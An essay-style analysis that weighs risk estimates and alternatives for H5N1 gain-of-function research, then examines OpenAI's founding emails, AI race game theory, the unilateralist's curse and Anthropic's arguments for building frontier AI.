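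Defenders of the experiments said the results would improve surveillance and give vaccine makers a head start. Some added that only the experiment could prove that a few mutations were enough to let H5N1 spread between mammals, which some experts had doubted. The wider threat was real, since flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century, and the virologists had not created it. Critics focused on whether the work would help, whether something safer would help as much, and whether the benefit was worth the risk.

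### An estimate of the deaths

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health-security specialist Thomas Inglesby tried to put a number on the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three quantities:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does

They estimated the chance of an accidental infection from American records of high-containment laboratories, which showed 4 such infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They took the chance that an infection would start a pandemic, 5% to 60%, from models of how outbreaks begin. Together these give each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in a year of work. To estimate the deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's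 7 billion people, as past pandemics had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

They estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (Their article puts the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, which must be a slip, because their inputs give about 17 million and only a figure of roughly that size produces 2,000 expected deaths.) Nobody would die in nearly every year, but the low estimate means that each laboratory has roughly a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 17 million people in a given year.

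The range is wide mainly because nobody can know in advance how deadly a new strain will be. Lipsitch and Inglesby said their figures might be too high, because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. The figures might also be too low, because other countries may have weaker safety standards and the estimate counts only deaths.

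### Fouchier's recalculation

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), recalculated the risk for his own laboratory. He concluded that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. The high end of his estimate is about 40 million times lower than the high end of the earlier one. The difference comes from eight assumptions, whose effects multiply.

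| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| None of the 4 recorded infections involved a virus, so the count is below 1 | 4 |
| His laboratory has 10 workers, and the average in the records was 34 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs prevent infections | 10 |
| Vaccination protects the staff | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs protect anyone exposed | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
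| Quarantine reduces their contacts | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |
| All together | about 40 million |

The three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each safety measure worked, and said he was assuming the factor of ten. He considered all his figures conservative.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, agreed that Fouchier's laboratory deserved some credit for its precautions, but called his factor of ten arbitrary. They thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times, and they found no data to support his figure for quarantine. They also accused him of counting some protection twice, since many workers in the American records had already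 received vaccines and prompt treatment.

The first row of the table is also weaker than it looks. With no events in 2,044 laboratory-years, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15%. This is only slightly lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby started with.

A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the factors as if each safeguard worked independently of the others. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can't reduce the total risk by more than a factor of ten, however well they work in the other nine cases. Fouchier assumed they would reduce it by a factor of at least 500. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which staff took dangerous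 material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe, so the precautions there couldn't protect people in the next laboratory.

Fouchier also had supporting evidence. He knew of no laboratory infection in ten years of transmission studies, and of no recorded release in more than a century of flu research. Critics often cite the flu strain that appeared in 1977, which many scientists think came from a laboratory accident. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories then had little containment. His laboratory was plausibly much safer than average. But the chance that he had overlooked something was far greater than his figure of one in 33 billion, so that figure can't be a sensible estimate of the overall risk.

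The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later assessed the risk separately for the US government. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of an accident in American research of this type causing a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Even the low figure is several hundred thousand times Fouchier's. The number of laboratories can't explain the difference, because only 14 were doing this kind of flu work in 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*.

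Fouchier also argued that the next pandemic was much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This holds even on his critics' own numbers, since one natural pandemic every 30 years is a chance of about 3.3% a year, and ten laboratories would add between 0.1% and 1% a year at the rates Lipsitch and Inglesby used. But the higher natural risk helps the defence only if the research makes natural pandemics rarer or less deadly. If a laboratory pandemic would be about as bad as a natural one, the ten laboratories would have to prevent between 3% and 30% of the harm from natural pandemics to offset the harm they could be expected to cause.

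### If the virus is harmless to people

Fouchier also thought the danger was small because his viruses had adapted to ferrets, so they would probably spread less well among people and kill fewer of them. Virologists have often made a virus less harmful to humans by growing it in other animals, and they have made vaccines this way.

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would undermine the reason for doing the work. If a quarter of the strains made in ferrets were highly dangerous to people and the rest were mild, they said, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which would still be very high. But health officials who looked for the same mutations in wild viruses would be focusing on the wrong strain at least three times out of four.

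Fouchier answered that researchers can still learn about airborne spread from ferrets, just as they have learned about the immune system from mice, provided that they check the results before applying them to people. This is a fair defence of basic science, but not of the surveillance claim, which depends on ferret results predicting what a virus will do in humans. The better the results predict this, the more dangerous the experiments are.

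### The alternatives test

Lipsitch had already argued, with the Yale epidemiologist Alison Galvani, that the experiments would be wrong even if they had some benefits. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they applied the Nuremberg Code, rules for experiments on human beings that American judges laid down in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. The code requires an experiment to yield results for the good of society that are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". Lipsitch and Galvani thought this principle applied even more strongly to research that endangers the public, although people who might catch an escaped virus are not subjects in the experiment.

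The test is how much the dangerous experiment adds to everything else the same money could buy. They argued that it adds little to surveillance. Countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of severe bird flu between 2008 and 2013, but the main American database received only about 1,400 complete or partial H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were over eight months old when they became public. A dangerous strain could have spread widely before anyone checked it against a list of mutations. Such a list is also unreliable, since the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. Most of China's live bird markets stayed open even when another bird flu, H7N9, was infecting people, which was a much clearer warning than a mutation on a list.

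Officials did use the ferret results. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the same mutations in viruses there. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether those viruses were more dangerous than others, so nobody could tell whether sending the teams was a good decision. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked a mutation that experts treated as a warning sign.

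On vaccines, Lipsitch and Galvani cited vaccine developers, who said that they had made many vaccines without knowing in molecular detail how a disease spreads. An experiment also explores only a few of the ways in which a virus could evolve, so a stockpile based on it might not match the strain that eventually arrives. They proposed safer work instead:

- computer models of flu proteins
- laboratory studies of single proteins, or of viruses that can't reproduce
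- comparisons of natural strains from birds and people
- animal studies of seasonal flu strains, to which people already have some immunity
- research on how human and animal bodies resist natural flu viruses
- vaccines that work against many strains, and faster ways of making vaccines

Defenders reply that a single protein can't show what a whole virus will do. Lipsitch and Galvani accept this up to a point, writing that a full understanding of human transmission will eventually require studies of intact viruses. They suggest studying how existing seasonal strains came to spread among people, which would be safer because of the immunity people already have. But that can't prove that H5N1 could do the same, and the defenders are right that only making the virus could settle whether it could spread between ferrets. (AI companies say something similar when they argue that safety research needs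 frontier models.)

So the result of the test depends on how one describes the good. The experiment has no substitute if the aim is to find out whether H5N1 can become transmissible through the air between mammals, but a better vaccine is an alternative if the aim is to save lives in the next pandemic. The test in American funding rules at the time was whether a safer method could answer "the same scientific question", so researchers could pass it by making the question narrow enough. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted the test to be about public health instead. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, made a similar criticism of the framework that followed.

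Saving lives is the better description of the good, because it is the only proposed benefit that might justify risking millions of deaths. Proof that H5N1 could spread between ferrets might still have saved lives by persuading governments to prepare. But some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations.

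### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Such work is usually called gain-of-function research, though the term also covers many harmless experiments. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on these viruses. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a 2016 editorial, warned that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely important work was to go undone or move elsewhere.

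The Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a framework for reviewing proposals to enhance potential pandemic viruses, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Outsiders could not easily check how well it worked. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to make the process transparent and publish its reviews in advance. A 2024 policy combined the framework with older rules on research that others could misuse. In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a stricter policy.

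That policy arrived on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that produces, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. One of them is making a biological agent more transmissible, so experiments like those of 2011 would almost certainly be ineligible for federal funding. An independent body whose members have no conflicts of interest must review borderline proposals. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research.

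The policy sets two deadlines for the agencies' detailed guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued the guidance and set up the review process.

The American Society for Microbiology said that the ban would weaken the country's ability to deal with outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules, said that the policy could turn out to be either too lax or too strict. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 that quoted him, reported that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so the calculation behind the case against airborne H5N1 doesn't apply to it.

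### Checking the claim from outside

Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, who worked in secret, the flu researchers published their reasons and safety measures, so outsiders could examine the claim that the experiments were needed before the government paid for more. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct the official risk assessment. Fouchier had an obvious interest in the answer because he worked in the field and held a related patent, both of which he declared. But he also knew his laboratory better than his critics did.

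The two sides' estimates remained millions of times apart even after both had published their arithmetic. But publishing it let anyone see which assumptions mattered and which of them more evidence might settle. Regular blood tests of laboratory staff, for example, would help show how many infections go unnoticed, but in 2015 many high-containment laboratories did not do them.

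## OpenAI's founding: building before Google did

The founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wanted to build powerful AI before another company did. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

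These messages became public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them along with many others. Altman's email isn't neutral, because he was trying to recruit a rich backer, but it is better evidence of his reasons than most company statements, since he wasn't defending himself to the public.

### The case against Google

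Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and was clearly committed to AI. But Altman went further and claimed that nobody could stop AI. He gave no evidence for this, and in 2015 no government had tried to stop it.

Altman did consider regulation. His May email said the project would "aggressively support" it, and by June he was planning a public letter calling for it. But he advised Musk to hold the letter back until the laboratory was under way, when Altman could present it as the view of someone building AI himself. He therefore knew of a less dangerous option than building AI, but gave it lower priority. OpenAI later gave a respectable reason for this in its Charter, the 2018 statement of its principles, which said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Governments may well listen more closely to someone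 who is building AI, but nobody had yet tested what advocacy alone could achieve.

Google was ahead of OpenAI. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a July 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, estimated that one of Google's AI laboratories had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. OpenAI had 600. It was much less clear how close Google was to powerful AI. In February 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Sutskever answered that nobody could build such AI yet, because the key ideas were missing. Arthur Compton followed the same rule as Musk when he guessed at German progress in 1942, and the drawback in both cases is that a builder who always overestimates the rival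 will always find a reason to hurry.

The founders worried less about an accident at Google than about Google's power. Musk said that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders' answer was to spread the technology widely. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that this might increase the danger. Sutskever summarised the worry that, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

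### One person in control

The founders' fear of Google's power raised an awkward question about their own. In June 2015, Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, would decide what counted as "the good of the world" when it wasn't obvious. Two years later, the founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars and would have to set up a for-profit company to raise it. Musk wanted to run the company and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

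On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that they could not accept the proposed structure, which gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk ended the talks within ten minutes and left OpenAI the following February.

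OpenAI chose and published these emails to use against Musk, but they also contain unflattering details about the other founders. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return influence them during the negotiation. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. The founders' fear of Google seems to have been sincere, but money and ambition also motivated them from early on.

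Their objection to Musk applies to anyone who argues for building AGI before a rival does. Building it before a would-be dictator helps only if somebody can restrain whoever builds it first. Altman still expresses this concern. According to Euronews (2026), he wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is for nobody to have the ring.

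### A clause for coming second

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". A version of this went into the Charter, which committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

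In its Charter, OpenAI pledged to help a rival that was safe enough, so its purpose could succeed even if it didn't win. But OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified, and its founders had started it because they thought the leading rival, Google, was not safe enough. The Charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

OpenAI has not withdrawn the clause or repeated it. In late June 2026, the Charter was still on the company's website with the clause in it. Two months earlier, Altman (2026) had published *Our principles*, which left out the clause and didn't mention the Charter. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That would allow a joint pause, which the Charter did not mention, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to give up the lead to anyone. Euronews took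 the change to mean that the company would no longer step aside. Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he gave no reason for this change.

### What the trial settled

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its nonprofit purpose and enriching themselves. The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on 18 May and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors did not rule on the accusations themselves, so the outcome doesn't show whether the founders kept to their original purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

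Altman told the court that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. In December 2015, Altman and Musk had drafted an announcement of a nonprofit with no obligation to make money. By October 2020, Altman had written in a message, which Internal Tech Emails quotes from the court documents, that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars".

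Once the founders had decided that they must beat Google, whatever that required also looked necessary: first higher salaries, then enormous computers, then investors who expected a return. Each step was reasonable if one accepted the step before. But OpenAI's nonprofit form had been part of the reason to trust it more than Google, and the founders weakened that reason to keep up. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and Brockman's share about $30 billion, so Lord Coleridge's worry about letting "him who is to profit" judge the necessity applies here.

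In its 2024 post, OpenAI called itself the leading AI research lab and said it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader. It was no longer the underdog it had been in 2015, and it had begun to cite rivalry between states as well as with Google. Google was still competing, so OpenAI's original reason for building hadn't lapsed as completely as the fear of a German bomb had.

### Did OpenAI restrain the field?

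The founders got part of what they wanted, because Google doesn't control frontier AI alone. OpenAI has also shown recent signs of restraint. In September 2026, after Altman had backed Amodei's call to slow down, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The same month, it ruled out going public in 2026 because of its safety concerns.

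This evidence is thin. It comes eleven years after the founding, and Yildirim notes that many people suspect the companies' motives because they want relief from antitrust law. The delayed share sale also shows how a company can put itself at a disadvantage when it alone holds back. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, pointed out that the delay might leave Anthropic more room for its own share sale.

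The evidence that OpenAI sped up AI development begins with its launch. On 11 December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best people, or DeepMind would beat OpenAI. In 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

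ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had more effect on Google than any of this. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from general release. It announced a public rival to ChatGPT within ten weeks, and in April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories. The timing suggests Google was responding to OpenAI, though it might have released something soon anyway.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, on the theory that a more careful developer should be at the frontier. According to Fortune (2023), Musk had hoped that OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google. He came to think that OpenAI needed a counterweight too, and started xAI in March 2023. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity and, for that reason, racing each other to build a superintelligent AI.

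OpenAI has probably accelerated AI more than it has restrained it. Its defenders can reply that preventing a monopoly required this acceleration, and the two effects are hard to separate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, credits competition with driving progress and with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". A company that enters a field to break up one firm's power does so by competing, and competition also leaves less time for safety. The founders of 2015 worried mainly about concentration of power, and people who worry mainly about losing control of AI should judge their decision more harshly.

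### How the argument makes itself true

Altman's reason for building AI was that others would build it. Once OpenAI existed, it gave Musk the same reason to start xAI. The sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in 1948 with the example of a financially sound bank. Customers hear a rumour that the bank will fail and hurry to take out their money, and their withdrawals make it fail. Each customer is right that the bank is about to fail, but it would survive if they all believed it was safe.

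Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an AI race of this kind as a game. There are two players, whom Tan pictures mainly as the United States and China, and neither minds risk for its own sake. Whoever deploys AGI first is the leader. Let V be the value of safe AGI, π the chance that the leader's AGI is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the leader's investment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

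leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines because a catastrophe harms a player who follows as much as one who leads. The term therefore cancels out when a player compares the two choices, and leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But leading is better than a world in which nobody deploys only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. When πV falls between these two thresholds, each player races even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody deployed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

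*These figures are illustrative.* Take V = 10, D = 20, I = 1 and π = 0.5.

| Outcome for a player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Lead | 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 |
| Follow | −10 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 |

Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow.

Tan calls it "benevolent preemption" when a player also believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. This belief adds a "saviour premium" to the incentive to lead, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. Suppose the player gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%. The expected loss from following rises from 10 to 12. Leading would be the better choice even if safe AGI were worth nothing, since the expected loss would then be 11. The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of AI have the strongest reason to race. Tan's examples are Amodei,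 Musk and Altman. If two players each believe that they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, so even a player who really is safer can add to the danger by hurrying.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who studied the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first.

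Suppose the player isn't certain that the rival will deploy, and let *b* be the chance that it does if the player waits. In the example without the premium, the expected loss is 10*b* from waiting and 6 from deploying, so the player should deploy only if *b* is above 60%. If a catastrophe is twice as bad (D = 40), *b* has to be above 80%. So a bigger danger does deter a player who isn't sure about the rival, and Tan's claim that it makes no difference holds only when *b* is 1. With the saviour premium and D back at 20, the threshold falls from 60% to 50%. Altman's "almost definitely not" was a claim that *b* was close to 1, and nearly everything else in his argument depends on it.

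Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. This may fit two states competing for military dominance, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell rival models at the same time. Sharing the prize would ease the pressure to deploy early. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 48% of the prize would leave neither player a reason to deploy before deploying was in their joint interest. The Charter's clause addressed the same problem in a less demanding way, by letting OpenAI come second honourably. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they do not change the payoffs. That is too pessimistic if a pause that each side can verify changes what each expects the other to do.

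### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous project can also go ahead without any race. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) described one way this can happen, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose building something would be a mistake, and five well-meaning groups each consider it separately, with a 20% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one builds it is about 67%. With ten groups, that chance rises to about 89%. Even if no group is careless, the most optimistic one determines whether the project goes ahead.

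Tan treats the saviour premium as a version of the curse, but they work differently. Racing players respond to each other, whereas the five groups needn't know that the others exist. The curse can lead to a race, since the group that starts by mistake gives the other four a rival.

Bostrom and colleagues recommended that a group in this position be more reluctant to act alone than its own judgement suggests. If the five groups built only when at least three of them approved, the chance of the mistake would fall from 67% to about 6%. These figures hold only if the groups err independently, and AI companies don't, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five always made the same error, the chance would be 20% with or without a vote. The curse also doesn't show that building is bad. If building were good, having five groups would make it very unlikely that all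 of them wrongly held back.

DeepMind was already developing AI when OpenAI was founded, so in OpenAI's case the curse is more useful for explaining how so many companies joined AI development than how it began. Any group with enough money could enter, and those who thought entry unwise had no say.

### When each builder is right

The founders can fairly reply that a belief that drives a race can still be true for everyone in it. Google would almost certainly have gone on without OpenAI in 2015, and by 2023 Musk could be even surer that OpenAI would go on without him. In Merton's example of a bank run, a customer who left their money in the bank would have lost it without preventing the collapse. A company that stops because it has noticed this pattern may likewise give up its influence while the race continues.

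This answers the charge that the founders were irrational or insincere. It helps less with the tests of alternatives and own contribution, because the founders were more like a bank's largest depositor than its small customers. Instead of joining the queue to withdraw, the largest depositor can promise to leave its money in if others do, or ask the government to guarantee everyone's deposits. When Altman wrote to Musk, the two could get a hearing from governments and the press, and within months they had announced a billion dollars in funding and hired some of the best researchers in the field.

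An AI company can make the same kind of offer by publishing the conditions under which it would stop if its rivals did too, and letting outsiders check. If the rivals refuse, the company has lost very little and has better evidence than Altman had in 2015 that they can't be stopped.

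## Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so when they started their own company to make AI safer, they knew that such a company could end up accelerating AI development. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei describes their approach as a "middle way" between building AI recklessly fast and not building it at all.

*Claude's Constitution* says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably approach advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. Companies rarely admit this about their main product. It adds that Anthropic takes full responsibility for its actions regardless. In criminal law terms, Anthropic is claiming a justification (that the act was right) rather than an excuse (that the actor was not to blame). Anthropic must therefore show that building AI is right given how badly the world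 is handling it, even though Anthropic's own conduct is a fair-sized part of that response.

### Three claims

Anthropic makes three claims, each supporting a different amount of AI development. The oldest is that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic argued in *Core Views* (2023) that large models differ in kind from small ones, that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It accepted that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but thought careful researchers who stayed far behind the frontier would learn too slowly.

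By September 2026 Amodei was using similar reasoning to argue for slowing down. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, safety researchers already have the models they need for now, and Anthropic has no reason to hurry the next one for their sake. A defender could answer that the next generation will have problems that this one can't reveal. That is probably true, but it will be true of every generation, so it can't help anyone decide when to stop.

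Anthropic's second claim is that a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful too, an idea known as the "race to the top". In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei lists several ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, they may match its practices to attract the same staff, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. He gives the most detail about hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

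This partly answers an old complaint in Andy Matuschak's notes on *Core Views*, that the document never explained why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei now has an explanation, but he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also points out that people who want a job at Anthropic may cite whatever they think it likes to hear, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts staff. The new staff also help Anthropic to build faster, whatever their reasons for joining.

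The third claim is that abstaining would leave the field to worse actors, whether careless companies or authoritarian states. (Whether China is really in such a race is a separate question.) Anthropic's own growth has strengthened this claim, which justifies carrying on much better than it justified starting. When the founders were deciding whether to start, abstaining meant one fewer company. Today it would mean closing one of the leading developers, and many of its staff and customers would move to companies that might take less care.

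### Leading or keeping up

A company a few months behind the leaders can still study dangerous models and offer customers a more careful alternative. Only the race to the top gives Anthropic a reason to be in front. Amodei writes that this strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

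The case for leading therefore depends on whether the additional influence is worth the additional speed. Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates the strategy, but he doesn't estimate either. Mowshowitz thinks the trade is a bad one. He argues that a leading company draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low.

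Anthropic seems to have once weighed this differently. In 2023, a reader commenting on Anthropic's *Core Views* reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research was relevant, but not in the lead, to avoid accelerating the race. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, similarly writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was saying publicly that "you can't do safety from second place", a claim that Amodei's footnote contradicts.

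Amodei makes another concession in brackets. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This fits his argument, because if nobody could build AI safely, a careful builder would be little better than a careless one. *Core Views* even described what Anthropic would do in that case, which was to gather evidence that safety methods don't work and raise the alarm. But the condition is very demanding. Anthropic would stop on concluding that safe AI is impossible, which is much harder to establish than that nobody yet knows how to build it. Amodei doesn't name any observation that would change his mind. (Anthropic once had a more specific pledge to pause, which it has dropped.)

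### What Anthropic gave up and who followed

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its concern for safety. Amodei replied with nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the exchange.

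Two questions help in judging these decisions. The first is whether Anthropic had to give anything up to take a precaution, since a careless company would also take precautions that required no sacrifice. The second is whether rivals followed, because the race to the top is a theory about how rivals respond. The table omits one of Amodei's nine examples, a dispute with the Pentagon, and adds the outside evaluators Anthropic has since let in.

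| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 | Political risk, but little change to its own practice | They have to, by law |
| Holding Mythos back for four months | Much of a lead of several months | Unclear |
| Strict biological safeguards | Lost sales | Not fully, since some advertise against them |
| Refusing companies controlled from China | Lost revenue | Unclear |
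| Supporting limits on chip exports | Small, since they also hold back Chinese rivals | No, OpenAI has stopped supporting them |
| Detailed reports on its models | Staff time and some embarrassment | Others publish them, but OpenAI did so early too |
| An essay proposing regulation | Small | Unclear |
| Giving 5% of stock to a public benefit fund | Large | Unclear |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Loss of secrecy | Partly |

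The best example of a real sacrifice by Anthropic is its delay in releasing Mythos, a class of models that are very good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had the first of them in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it shared them only with a few partners in cyber defence. Amodei wrote that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Going by those dates, Anthropic gave up about half of its eight-month lead over that rival, and defenders gained four months to repair their software. But delaying a release does not by itself slow a company's internal work with a model.

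Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions had substantial costs, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. It is also hard to find a rival that copied the expensive decisions. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict Claude's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this strictness to win customers. This is good evidence that the safeguards cost Anthropic some business and that those rivals have not matched them.

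Expensive precautions pose a problem for the race to the top, because they show that a company is sincere but give rivals the least reason to copy them. Rivals will voluntarily copy a precaution only if it benefits them, for example by attracting staff or customers. So when Amodei stresses how much Anthropic gave up, he answers people who doubt his motives but slightly weakens his case that market forces will spread good practice.

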